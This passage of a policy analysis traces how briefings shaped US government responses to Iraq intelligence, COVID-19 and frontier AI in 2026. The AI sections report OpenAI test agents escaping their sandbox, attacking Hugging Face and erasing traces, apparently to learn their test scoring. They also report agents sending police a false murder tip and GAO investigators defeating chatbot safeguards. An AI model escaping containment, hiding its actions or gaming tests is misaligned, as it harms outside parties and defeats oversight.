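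Many senators relied on briefings and summaries instead of reading the full report. John Kerry, who voted for war, said he had read only the summary because he "got it from them straight", meaning from senior officials. Russ Feingold also attended briefings but was unconvinced and voted against the war.

The number of senators who read the full estimate probably matters less than critics of the war have suggested. The dissents were also in its short summary, most of which the government declassified in 2003, so a senator could learn that the agencies disagreed without reading all 92 pages. Those who did read the full estimate drew opposite conclusions. Patrick Leahy found enough in it to vote against the war, whereas Pat Roberts said it had convinced him that Saddam Hussein had the weapons. Bob Graham, the committee's chairman, voted no and cited the dissents, according to PolitiFact's *When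 a briefing isn't as good as a book*.

In the classified text, the agencies admitted that they had "little specific information" on Iraq's chemical stockpile, then estimated its size. They left that admission out of the public version, and a senator who had seen the original could not quote the missing words to voters.

The Senate authorised the war by 77 votes to 23 and the House by 296 to 133, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Some in Congress Rethinking War Vote Based on False Data*. In the Senate, 29 Democrats joined 48 Republicans in favour. Because Vice President Cheney could break a tie, 28 of those senators would have had to change sides to defeat the resolution. Closer reading of the intelligence could have changed some votes, but it is hard to imagine it changing 28 when several people who had read it supported the war.

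The main failure was that the warning about Iraq's weapons was wrong. In 2004 the Senate intelligence committee found that the main judgements were overstated or unsupported by the underlying reports (Kerr 2004, *Iraq Intelligence Failures*). Betts partly defended the analysts in *Two Faces of Intelligence Failure* (2007). He thought they had reason in 2002 to suspect that Iraq was hiding weapons, and faulted the agencies mainly for not making clear how little direct evidence they had.

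Many legislators also failed to absorb the dissents. But Bush was already campaigning for war when the senators asked for the estimate, so the estimate did not create the demand for it. Congress would probably have authorised the war without the estimate, though perhaps by a smaller margin.

### The coronavirus briefing of 24 January 2020

On 23 January 2020, the Senate Health Committee (2020) invited all senators to a briefing the next day on a new coronavirus spreading in China. About 14 came, according to a Politico report by Natasha Bertrand and Maggie Severns quoted in *Congress and Coronavirus* (2020). *Virus timeline finds few heroes inside Beltway as impeachment consumed Congress* (Dinan, 2020) also found that few senators attended. The Senate was trying Trump after his first impeachment, and senators had to submit their questions for the trial that day. A Republican aide told Politico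 that Democrats had at first suspected the briefing was an attempt to distract from the trial.

Politico called the session classified, but the senators who attended discussed it freely with reporters. Robert Redfield, the director of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), and Anthony Fauci of the National Institutes of Health led it. According to The Hill's *Top health officials brief senators on coronavirus as infections spread*, they expected more American cases but did not think travel restrictions were necessary yet, and they did not ask for more money. Fauci told reporters afterwards that the risk to the United States was "very low right now", and that the sign to watch for was sustained spread between people. Most senators left satisfied, but Richard Blumenthal said the country should be worried.

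A White House official later told Politico that the concern expressed at the time had been "rather intense". The reports from the day itself are more reliable, because by late March, when Politico published its account, critics were faulting the administration for reacting too slowly, and its officials had a reason to recall a stronger warning.

The immediate response was mild. In the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *SFRC and HELP Leadership Statement on Novel Coronavirus Outbreak Briefing*, four committee leaders promised to keep monitoring the outbreak. Two days later, Schumer asked the health department to declare an emergency, which would release $85 million. Patty Murray had praised the officials' response on the day of the briefing. On 28 January, she and other Democrats asked the department for updates, according to the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren's *Warren Joins Murray,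 Democrats in Pressing Health Department for Updates* (2020). At the end of the month, the department declared an emergency and Trump restricted travel from China, a step Fauci had said a week earlier was not under consideration.

Full attendance would probably have changed little, because the officials mostly reassured the senators who came. The officials' assessment was defensible on the evidence they had, but it was far too weak as a warning. Ellen Carlin, an infectious disease expert at Georgetown University, told Field (2022), for *If 167 hearings didn’t prepare Congress for the COVID pandemic, what will?*, that she had been following the news closely and had also thought the outbreak might be contained.

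A classified briefing on 25 February caused a different problem, because its secrecy made it harder for lawmakers to turn the warning into public pressure. Blumenthal said afterwards that an American outbreak was "virtually inevitable" and that there would be an outcry if the public heard what senators had heard. According to The Hill's *Exclusive investigation on the coronavirus pandemic*, members of both parties questioned why the information was secret. Even so, Congress approved $8.3 billion against the virus within ten days, over three times what the White House had requested. Stock markets were falling and cases were rising at the same time, so it is impossible to say how much the briefing contributed.

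The clearest case of lawmakers accepting a warning but not doing enough about it, pandemic preparedness, predates both briefings. Congress had held many hearings on pandemics and similar threats, and in June 2019 it passed a bipartisan law on preparing for them. At a hearing on 3 March 2020, Senator Mitt Romney learned that the country would need 3.5 billion masks and had 35 million in its stockpile.

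## Claude Mythos and confidential model testing in Washington, 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic warned officials in Washington that its model Claude Mythos Preview could find and exploit unknown flaws in widely used software. The warning came from the developer rather than from the government's own intelligence agencies. By August the White House had a procedure for examining such models before release but would not publish it.

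### Warnings before the launch

Anthropic announced Mythos on 7 April and gave it to about 40 companies so that they could repair their systems before other developers had similar models. Heise's *US government met with AI manufacturers before Mythos preview rollout* reports that Anthropic had already described the model's full capabilities to senior officials across the government. Co-founder Jack Clark later confirmed this, according to Cyber Daily's *Anthropic co-founder confirms Trump admin was informed about Mythos AI model* (2026). Heise also cites a CNBC report that officials held a call before the launch with the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, xAI, Microsoft and two cybersecurity companies.

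On the day of the launch, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, met the heads of several large banks at the Treasury. They wanted the banks to know about the risk and protect their systems, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic’s AI model scare sparks urgent US warning to bank CEOs*. The heads of Citigroup, Bank of America and Goldman Sachs were among those invited. Reuters' *Bessent, Powell warn CEOs of cyber risks posed by Anthropic's AI model* noted that most of the guests were already in Washington for other meetings. That made this one easier to arrange, but officials could hardly have organised it in response to an announcement made the same day. Anthropic's advance notice probably explains the timing.

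A Treasury spokesman told CBS News that a White House-led group of agencies was already carrying out "the first phases of a plan" (*Fed Chair Jerome Powell, Treasury's Bessent and top bank CEOs met*).

Some of the agencies most concerned could not try the model. Axios' *CISA lacks access to Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that CISA, the federal cyber defence agency, had no access two weeks after the launch, although some other agencies were using Mythos. In June, Defense One (2026) still described CISA's access as imminent. The Federal Reserve had no access for at least three months after warning the banks about the model, according to *The Fed rang the alarm about Anthropic's Mythos AI* (2026).

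Agencies without access depended largely on Anthropic's description, and Anthropic had its own interests. The Pentagon had labelled the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic was fighting the label in court, so having a model that the government needed improved its position. *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (Axios, 2026) reported that in mid-April the White House was negotiating to use Mythos in federal agencies while the effort to blacklist Anthropic continued. But UK AISI's tests independently confirmed that Mythos was unusually good at cyberattacks, so Anthropic was not simply advertising.

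### What the House saw

Later in April, Anthropic and OpenAI briefed staff of the House Homeland Security Committee in separate classified sessions. They discussed the security of critical infrastructure and a White House memo that accused China of "industrial-scale" copying of American models, according to Anews, which cited Axios. OpenAI had just begun a restricted release of its own cyber model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, so staff could compare the two companies' accounts.

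Committee members attended another briefing that week, on models with their safeguards removed. The presenters showed how such models could help someone plan violence. August Pfluger, a Republican, called it "very scary" afterward and said Congress and the executive branch should work with the industry on guardrails to "keep kids safe". Members said the session had made regulation seem more urgent.

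Pfluger's comment is decent evidence that the demonstration alarmed him, but it was about a different danger from the one in the classified sessions. Rules that stop a chatbot from helping a violent teenager would do little about a model that can hack into a bank. It is unclear whether the members saw a comparison with an ordinary search engine.

The same month, a House Oversight subcommittee held a roundtable with AI executives, academics and think-tank researchers. Eli Crane, a Republican, asked whether the country might be "engineering our own destruction", AP reported. Robert Atkinson, who founded a technology think tank, replied that he didn't think AI would kill us, but he wanted the government to fund safety research seriously. Several members brought up Mythos. Others asked about deepfake pornography, energy use, chatbots in federal offices or how to attract AI companies to their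 districts. Maxwell Frost, the senior Democrat on the subcommittee, said he had no faith that Congress would adopt sensible rules in time.

The first policy came from the White House instead.

### From a mandatory review to a voluntary one

In May the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director drafted a plan for the government to evaluate the most advanced models. Democratic senators Elizabeth Warren and Richard Blumenthal used press reports to reconstruct in a letter what happened to the plan. Li Dan describes the letter in detail in *共和党斥AI危险论，民主党质疑“大厂”影响特朗普AI政策*. The table combines that account with other reports on the plan's later versions.

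| | Early draft, May | Version Trump shelved on 21 May | Order he signed on 2 June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participation | Mandatory | Voluntary | Voluntary |
| Time for review | 60 days, then 75 days of testing by selected users | Reportedly 90 days | Up to 30 days |
| Power to block a model | Yes, if the risk was unacceptable | None | None |

According to the senators, the plan became voluntary after executives from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic objected. If this is right, Anthropic helped weaken the response after raising the alarm itself. Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk then reportedly complained to Trump, and the window shrank to 30 days.

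The senators oppose the administration and want to show that the industry captured its policy, but other accounts support parts of what they say. Officials had publicly compared the planned system to an "FDA for AI", referring to the agency that approves medicines, according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), by the lobbying firm BGR, describes the June order as a scaled-back version of the May text. It adds that Trump rejected the May text hours before he was due to sign it, reportedly because David Sacks, his former AI adviser, had raised concerns. Trump said that day that he didn't want to get in the way of America's lead, according to binarybreakaway's *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing* (2026).

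Trump signed the final order privately and without notice. Sam Altman was in Congress the next day to promote OpenAI's own proposals, which included mandatory review of models, according to Semafor's *AI lobbying intensifies around unlikely deal*. OpenAI's reported objection in May was therefore probably to that particular plan rather than to all mandatory testing.

### How the review works

The legal basis is Executive Order 14409. Unlike Biden's order, it imposes no duty on developers, and it bars using the review to create "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting" requirement, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*.

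The review has two stages. In the first, the government decides whether a model is powerful enough to be a "covered frontier model". The Treasury, CISA and the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and protects secret government networks, develop classified tests for advanced cyber abilities. The NSA's director then decides after consulting other officials, according to Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses*.

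In the second stage, the developer gives the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before other "trusted partners" receive it, and works with officials to choose those partners. Because this release is limited to those partners, the public may get the model considerably later.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identifies three possible gaps in the government's model review: a developer can refuse to take part, the definition of a covered model may be too narrow, and 30 days may be too short to find the dangers. The review also gathers sensitive details about many companies' models in government systems, which makes those systems a more attractive target for spies. Because the tests cover only cyber abilities, a model that is dangerous mainly in biology may never qualify as a covered model.

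Trump's order gives officials no power to stop a release if a model does badly in the review, but they can ask the developer to delay it, fix the problem or limit who gets the model. They also have stronger tools outside the review. Less than two weeks after Trump signed the order, the government used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to two newer models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, for all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States. Sources told Axios for *They screwed us* (2026) that officials who were struggling to keep up with the technology, and were on bad terms with the company, had hastily used a blunt instrument.

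Developers will remember this when they hear the word "voluntary". Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) calls the framework voluntary in form with "mandatory implications". That seems right for large American companies, which have many other dealings with the government, but the pressure depends on who holds office and how well those officials get on with the company.

### What the White House kept secret

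Officials finished the framework by the 1 August deadline and presented it to companies on 4 August. An official confirmed this to CBS News but gave no details of the framework's contents (*Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). The White House also would not disclose who had seen the framework or when companies would start using it, according to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026).

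The best description of the White House's framework for overseeing the most advanced AI is in tportal's *Bijela kuća dovršila okvir za nadzor najnaprednijeg AI-ja*, a Croatian summary of Axios reporting. The framework was supposed to set standards for confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider threats and the protection of companies' intellectual property. The White House was most secretive about the criteria for covered models and how they would be tested, which it would share only with developers and researchers who needed the information. Part of the rest was unclassified, but an official said the White House would not necessarily publish it.

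OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had commented on a draft. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported that they still had not seen the details of the final version on the morning of the meeting. Companies outside the meeting would have to decide whether to volunteer for a procedure they had not read.

The government has good reason to keep the tests secret, since a developer that knows the questions can train a model to do well on them, and an attacker could learn which methods worry the NSA. But it could publish the steps of the review, the time limits and the consequences of a bad result without revealing any of the tests.

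Senate Democrats tried several times to learn more. On 3 August five of them, including Mark Warner and Chris Coons, asked for an unclassified account of how the administration restricts access to models. They argued that a "black-box" process could drive customers to Chinese models and that a reliable system needed a statute, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight*. The White House had still not published the framework as of 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

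*Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* (Gold, 2026) made the letter from Warren and Blumenthal public on 6 October. They asked for the drafts of the order, records of contacts with technology companies, and the companies' answers to a 31-item questionnaire. They also asked which abilities the tests measured and what happened when a model failed. They set a deadline of 19 October, but it is unclear whether the administration answered. As members of the minority, they could not compel it to. Democrats will control Congress from January 2027, and their committee chairs will then be able to subpoena the documents.

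### Does Mythos explain the shift?

Trump had revoked Biden's order and, in December 2025, signed one against state AI laws. Mondaq therefore called the June order a "notable departure" and said the abilities of the newest models had prompted it. The Congressional Research Service saw more continuity, because the government was still relying on voluntary testing and existing powers. Both descriptions are fair, since Trump did not begin to regulate developers but did put security agencies in charge of examining their models, which he had shown no sign of wanting in 2025.

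Mythos probably prompted the order, which came eight weeks after the model's launch and deals almost entirely with cyber risk. The order also gives the Treasury a leading role, including a new clearinghouse for information about software flaws. This is an unusual role for a finance ministry, but it makes sense if the main advocate was Bessent, who had been warning banks about Mythos since April. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* describes the order as a victory for Bessent and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, over advisers such as Sacks who feared that testing would slow the industry.

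Bessent may have had other reasons to worry. Mueller (2026) reports in *Threats to US payment rails helped trigger Bessent’s AI worries* that warnings about the Federal Reserve's payment systems helped trigger his concern. Banks feared an outage that would stop them from sending money, and advanced AI models increased that fear, so this explanation overlaps with concerns about Mythos more than it competes with them.

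The model itself probably mattered more than the confidential briefings about it. Anthropic announced the main findings publicly on 7 April, and OpenAI had a cyber model within weeks. If Anthropic had briefed nobody in advance, officials would have learned much the same a little later. The most plausible effect of the briefings was that the Treasury and the Federal Reserve could approach the banks sooner. The briefings had less influence on the order's final form than company executives and rivalry among Trump's advisers did.

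On the scale from briefing to policy, the order was a binding decision for federal agencies. For the developers it was only a request.

### The testing centre and the White House

The Commerce Department had been testing models since Biden's presidency, under agreements that let it "receive access to major new models" from Anthropic and OpenAI before and after release. Early in Trump's second term, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the department's US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and kept the agreements. Ropes & Gray is therefore not quite right that the June order was the administration's first direct engagement with testing before release.

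But CAISI lost influence just as its subject became urgent. In April the White House forced CAISI's new director, a former Anthropic researcher, to resign within days. Some officials blamed the feud with Anthropic. In May CAISI announced it would work with Google, Microsoft and Musk's AI company, but the White House told it to take the announcement down. In June Cairncross and others told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models while agencies carried out the new order. Its testers kept working internally. OpenAI, which had a good relationship with the centre, publicly called for it to get more money and responsibility.

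The centre was then renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. Trump had ordered his administration on 29 September to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", so the new name does not mean that the centre now studies only AI far beyond human ability.

In October the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. Lutnick had invited both men to help run the centre about six months earlier, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. In November AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, citing two former officials, reported that the White House had recently asked people at the centre to report informally to one of its offices. By then the centre had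 no permanent director. Its budget was $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

Some people think the move could help the centre. A small unit in the Commerce Department is easy to ignore, and a White House official said poor coordination with the department prompted the move. Testers who work beside Cairncross and Kratsios can tell them about a dangerous result before they decide what to do about a model. The White House might also find the centre more money. Closer contact with decision-makers would give the centre the salience that, according to Erica Goldman, OTA lacked.

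Critics worry that officials will alter or suppress findings that embarrass the industry or the president. Cairncross, to whom some of the testers would report, had already helped to stop them publishing. AP found no case of anyone changing a result, but outsiders would be unlikely to notice one because the centre no longer publishes.

So far, the loss of access to the centre's assessments is better documented than any gain in its influence on policy. No White House decision is publicly known to have changed because of the centre's work since April, though a successful warning could easily stay secret too. Legislators must now ask the administration for the centre's assessments, and in August Congress began asking why. UK AISI's published reports show that an institute can be close to ministers and still make its work public.

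### The Accord and the task force

On 29 September, after OpenAI and other companies had disclosed that their agents had broken into outside systems, Trump and the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Musk's company signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. In 308 words, they agreed that each developer should have four layers of control: safeguards on its models, an internal team to check the safeguards, outside auditors, and a board committee to hear about problems and repairs. Trump called the agreement "morally binding", according to Common Dreams' *As Dangerous As It Is Absurd* (2026).

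None of those four layers sends information to the government, so a company could follow the Accord while officials learned nothing about a dangerous model. The Los Angeles Times' *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump’s calls* reported that the administration also didn't explain how it would check compliance. Sarah Myers West, a former adviser to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), pointed out that companies' voluntary commitments under Biden had at least included specific guidelines for tests and public reports.

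Trump then chose Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, to lead a Super Intelligence Task Force, which first met on 15 October. Clayton and Cairncross would oversee how companies implement the Accord. The task force set up three committees, according to CNA:

- reporting and response, under Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief
- critical infrastructure, under Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office
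- law enforcement and responsibility, under Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman

Michael's committee could close the gap in the Accord. Its job includes developing ways for laboratories to give the government "early warnings" and regular notice of "breaches, hacks, jailbreaks, and other issues". Most of these are incidents that have already happened. Unless "other issues" also covers worrying test results, a company that discovered another model like Mythos would have nothing to report until somebody misused it or it escaped.

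The White House has spoken as if companies already had a duty to report. When Anthropic disclosed in October that its agents had sent a false tip about a murder to the Philadelphia police, the White House said notification was "not optional". But the Accord contains no penalty for failing to report, and in December AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) still described it as voluntary.

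The task force may not last long enough to change this, because the White House set it up for only 120 days. It will end in February 2027 unless Trump extends it. Sacks, who had warned against overzealous testing, leads its study of the risks.

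## Congress after the Hugging Face attack of July 2026

In an attack from 11 to 13 July 2026, while the White House was still working on its procedure for examining new models, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the model-hosting company Hugging Face. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI found that its agents were probably responsible. The agents had escaped their test environment, reached the internet and tried to erase their traces, according to NDTV Profit (2026). On 26 August, OpenAI published a report on the attack, and METR, a research group that tests AI models, published an independent one. METR found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack, apparently to learn how their test was scored.

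Members of Congress could read about a real loss of control before anyone briefed them on it privately. By early December they had proposed several bills but passed no law in response.

### From the attack to the alarm

Ten days after the attack ended, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act in the House. It would require audits and transparency reports from developers of frontier models, according to Baeza Garcia's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (2026). The two had started work on AI legislation before the attack and had circulated a draft bill by early June.

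The alarm in Congress dates mainly from September. On September 8, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, left the industry and accused both companies of gambling with people's lives. Four days later, Dario Amodei of Anthropic urged AI companies to slow down, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk agreed. The Straits Times' *Alarm over AI grows as a divided US Congress struggles to act* and Solender's *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (2026) link the new urgency to these warnings from insiders.

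The attack made the warnings easier to believe. Republican Josh Hawley opened an investigation into OpenAI, and senators of both parties sent the company questions, as ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026) reported. In a letter pressing for a vote on their bill, Hawley and Richard Blumenthal wrote that recent incidents had "removed lingering doubts" about what rogue agents could do. Both senators already had little doubt about the risks before the attack, having proposed licences for advanced AI in 2023.

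### Who briefed Congress

On 14 September, the day Congress returned from its summer recess, Chuck Schumer demanded a classified briefing for all senators. He wanted senior officials to explain how they were testing powerful models, restricting technology transfers to China and preparing for AI-enabled cyberattacks, according to *Schumer seeks classified Senate briefing on AI risks and China* (2026). He had arranged such a briefing in 2023, when he was majority leader and the president was from his own party, but as minority leader he now depended on the administration's cooperation. It is unclear whether the briefing took place.

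Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent who sits with the Democrats, invited all senators to a private one-hour briefing on 16 September with three outside experts: Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose research helped make modern AI possible; Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, who has long argued for greater caution; and Ajeya Cotra, one of the independent researchers who had investigated the attack. In his invitation, he promised a discussion of the "extraordinary dangers" of AI, according to Curi's *Sanders convenes senators for AI briefing amid mounting alarm* (2026). No one from the leading AI companies was due to speak, according to Stan's *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* (2026), whereas technology executives had dominated Schumer's first forum in 2023.

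Hinton called the attack a "little Chernobyl". He thought lawmakers had "maybe a year, but not much more than a year" to act, NDTV Profit reported, citing NBC News. He told reporters after the session that AI was already designing better AI and would get out of control unless people slowed it down.

We don't know how many senators came or how many were Republicans, so we can't say much even about which lawmakers the session reached. Cotra's investigation gave her a good basis for telling senators what the agents had done. But Sanders had already proposed a pause on AI development, and a sceptical Republican could easily have taken the session for advocacy. If politicians trust neutral staff more than campaigners, as Camp and colleagues suggested after their experiments with lobbyists, senators might have found the same facts more convincing from a government tester.

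House Democrats met privately to discuss AI on 15 September, according to AP's *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation*. Speaker Mike Johnson wanted members to meet the heads of AI companies. On 29 September he had lunch at the White House with Trump and executives including Amodei. Afterwards he promised "steady hands at the wheel" but no legislation, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026). The lunch did not visibly change his position, although one of the guests had spent the month calling for more oversight.

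The Senate Commerce Committee planned its own classified briefing for mid-November. Its chairman, Ted Cruz, invited officials including Sean Cairncross and Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees chip export controls at the Commerce Department. They were to discuss Anthropic's Mythos model, what the government knew about loss-of-control events that were not public, and new powers that Congress might create. Cruz postponed the briefing days beforehand, during a scandal over Nvidia's chip sales and suspected Chinese espionage that had brought Kessler under scrutiny (Brugger, *Classified briefing set to include embattled Commerce official is postponed*). It is unclear whether he has rescheduled it. The agenda overlapped heavily with Schumer's request from two months earlier, which suggests that at least this committee still wanted answers.

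Congress got new evidence from its own auditor, GAO, whose investigators secretly tested Claude, Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT in spring 2026. They got past each chatbot's safeguards in less than 12 hours and obtained information that could help someone carry out an attack, according to MeriTalk (2026). GAO released its report on 18 November. The investigators also used outside sources and their own experience to assemble their plans, so the test shows that the safeguards were weak but not how much a chatbot would help an attacker.

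Several senators tried to inform the executive branch or press it to act. On 24 September Todd Young, one of the four hosts of the 2023 forums, asked Secretary of State Marco Rubio to arrange formal talks between the National Security Council, AI developers and cyber experts, according to Gold's *Republican presses White House for more AI oversight* (2026). In October Mike Rounds, another host, and Democrat Maria Cantwell wrote to Jay Clayton, who leads the White House task force on AI, to ask for a national strategy on AI safety and cyber defence. They wrote again on 18 November, warning that AI's ability to find and exploit software flaws was improving faster than the country's defences, and called for security standards for autonomous agents. The letters stated public positions but did not require anyone to act.

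### The stalled talks

The bill with the best chance in 2026 was a draft by Senators John Thune (the Republican majority leader), Cruz, and Amy Klobuchar (a Democrat). On 10 September, Gold reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (2026) that senators might introduce it the following week. The next day, in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (2026), she reported a dispute over how far the bill should go.

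Under the draft, the commerce secretary could have demanded proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, a requirement known as a duty of care, and could have sent government auditors to test the company's products. The negotiators were considering a role for federal courts when the government wanted to block a model's release. They also discussed pre-emption, under which the federal law would stop states from enforcing their own rules on certain AI risks. Reuters could not establish what would count as "reasonable", though the duty of care would depend on that definition (*US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe*, 2026).

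By 29 September the talks had stalled, according to Everett and Gold's *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (2026). Cruz said the two sides had no agreement and that his committee could not vote on a bill before the lame-duck session, the weeks between the election and the start of the new Congress. In November Brugger said the effort had collapsed before the election, but expected it to resume in the new Congress.

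On 16 September, the day of Sanders's briefing, Republican senator John Kennedy asked for unanimous consent to advance a bill requiring a "kill switch" in advanced models. Unanimous consent lets the Senate pass a bill at once, but a single objection stops it, and fellow Republican Rand Paul objected. The briefing is very unlikely to have prompted Kennedy's bill, because it was held the same afternoon as his request.

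On 29 September Mark Warner, a Democrat, asked the Senate to pass a bill creating an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department, but Cruz objected. The board would set enforceable standards for developers, who would have to report safety incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if an incident posed an imminent threat to national security.

### The bills

| Bill | Sponsors or negotiators | Main duty | Latest reported status |
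|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Obernolte (R), Trahan (D) | Audits and transparency reports for frontier developers | Trahan was rewriting it in November; Obernolte had not agreed to the changes |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Ted Lieu (D), Nathaniel Moran (R) | Developers must be able to slow, suspend or shut down their most powerful systems | In the House in mid-September, with no vote planned before the election |
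| AI Emergency Button Act | Kennedy (R) | Companies selling advanced models must build in a kill switch and would control it themselves | Blocked on 16 September |
| S. 2938 | Hawley (R), Blumenthal (D) | A federal programme to assess and monitor AI systems | Sponsors were asking for a vote on 15 September |
| AI Safety Board bill | Warner (D), Brian Schatz (D) | Give a new board access to models 45 days before release, adopt safety plans, report incidents | Blocked on 29 September |
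| Unpublished Senate draft | Thune (R), Cruz (R), Klobuchar (D) | Prove reasonable precautions, accept government auditors | Talks collapsed before the election |
| Superintelligence bills | Sanders (I), Greg Casar (D) | Ban superintelligence and pause the most advanced development | In committee in November |
| Clauses for the annual defence bill | Members of both parties | Tighter controls on advanced chip exports to China | Under negotiation on 1 December |

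As in 2024, the defence bill had the best prospects of passing. Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* lists only chip measures among the AI provisions that lawmakers were trying to attach to the bill. One would permanently ban sales of the most advanced chips to China. Johnson and Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, both supported adding chip restrictions. It is unclear whether the final bill will also include anything on testing models or reporting incidents.

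The chip clauses gained support after the Nvidia scandal, so a single event can still move Congress quickly. But the clauses also fit what leaders of both parties already wanted to do about China. Responding to the Hugging Face attack meant regulating American companies, which the President opposed.

### The case for restraint

Paul argued that Congress should understand the technology before imposing broad requirements. He warned that an open-ended duty to install kill switches could apply to search engines and medical software. He asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into their analysis of drug prescriptions. He offered to set up a bipartisan committee to study superintelligence and possible safeguards, but Kennedy refused because he thought another study would only delay action, according to News' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence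 risks* (2026).

Cruz said he shared the safety concerns but thought Warner's bill gave the board and the Commerce Department too much authority. He wanted a role for "independent judges" and a single federal standard in place of differing state laws. He also said Congress should not legislate on AI "hastily or in a closed manner".

Johnson was most worried about China, and told CNN that if Congress rushed into an emergency session to regulate AI, "we will lose the race to China". He wanted lawmakers to treat AI like earlier technologies and avoid stifling American innovation. Trump said the government already had enough power to regulate and prosecute technology companies.

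Cruz's point about officials' discretion deserves more weight than his opponents gave it. A court could restrain decisions like June's export controls on Anthropic's models, which officials had reportedly imposed in haste. Better drafting could mostly resolve Paul's worry about doctors, since a bill can exempt ordinary software and put the duty on the company that trains the model. Johnson's argument is harder to test. Warner's 45-day wait would delay American developers, but how much that would help Chinese competitors depends on how far behind they are.

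### Why the alarm did not produce a law

Lawmakers' inexperience with AI may lead to worse drafting, but it doesn't explain why the bills stalled. Some advocates thought Congress didn't know enough about the technology. The Senate's security office allows staff to use three basic chatbots but no agents, the kind of system that attacked Hugging Face, according to NPR's *As Congress confronts AI, Senate lawmakers are shut off* (2026). Adam Kovacevich, who heads a technology industry group, complained that lawmakers were writing rules for tools many of them had never used. But Warner said he had not met a member of either party who thought Congress could leave AI alone. Even if he exaggerated, the senators who blocked bills did not deny that there was a risk.

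Republican control explains more, especially in the House, where the Speaker largely decides what reaches a vote. On or shortly before 17 September, 107 House Democrats asked Speaker Johnson to cancel the coming recess and vote on AI safeguards, according to Stan's *Action, not vacation* (2026). He had already signalled that the House would not act before the recess. Committee chairs also choose hearing topics. The House Science Committee's *Research and Technology Subcommittee Hearing* (2026) on 1 December was about how AI improves American lives and advances discovery.

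But some Republicans also wanted Congress to act on AI. Kennedy, Hawley and Moran had safety bills of their own, Thune was negotiating one, and Anna Paulina Luna called for a special session on AI. We don't know how a full vote on any of these bills would have gone, because one senator's objection is enough to block unanimous consent.

Trump's opposition was probably the largest obstacle. He dismissed the idea of AI taking over the world as a "hoax" and suggested he would not sign new rules. Overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in both chambers, so Republicans who supported a bill risked angering him over something that might never become law. AP reported that House Speaker Mike Johnson had largely deferred to the White House, so Trump's opposition could stop a bill in the House without a veto.

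The election calendar explains only part of the delay. When the House returned on 14 September, it had four working days before a six-week break, too few to pass a complicated bill without an agreement already in place. But Congress came back in November, and Schatz had wanted to deal with AI in that session. Congress has also moved quickly in emergencies, such as the 2008 financial crisis and the Covid pandemic. The Hugging Face attack alarmed members but did not cause comparable harm to the public.

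Competition with China is less convincing as a separate explanation. Thune also wanted to win the race, but he thought Congress could guard against the most serious threats without slowing American companies. For chips, rivalry with China was a reason to regulate.

Disagreement about remedies best explains why the Senate talks failed, since the majority leader himself wanted a bill. Republicans and Democrats had to agree on who could stop a release and whether states could keep their own laws. Remedies were already in dispute before the attack. The House Commission on AI and the Innovation Economy's *House AI Commission Joint Statement on Proposed Discussion Draft on AI* (2026), issued on 4 June by Lieu and two other Democrats, rejected Obernolte and Trahan's draft as inadequate to "the enormity of the moment". Democrats' own positions ranged from a ban, which Sanders wanted, to mandatory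 reports of catastrophic risks, which some of his colleagues would have accepted.

More briefings could help with some of this. For example, evidence on how well government testers find dangerous behaviour would help Congress judge whether 45 days with a model is long enough, but it would not settle how much power Texas or California should keep.

AI falls under several committees, and rivalry between them made agreement harder. This was probably a minor obstacle in 2026, because the Senate talks included the chairman of the committee that oversees the Commerce Department, but it may matter more in 2027.

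### January 2027

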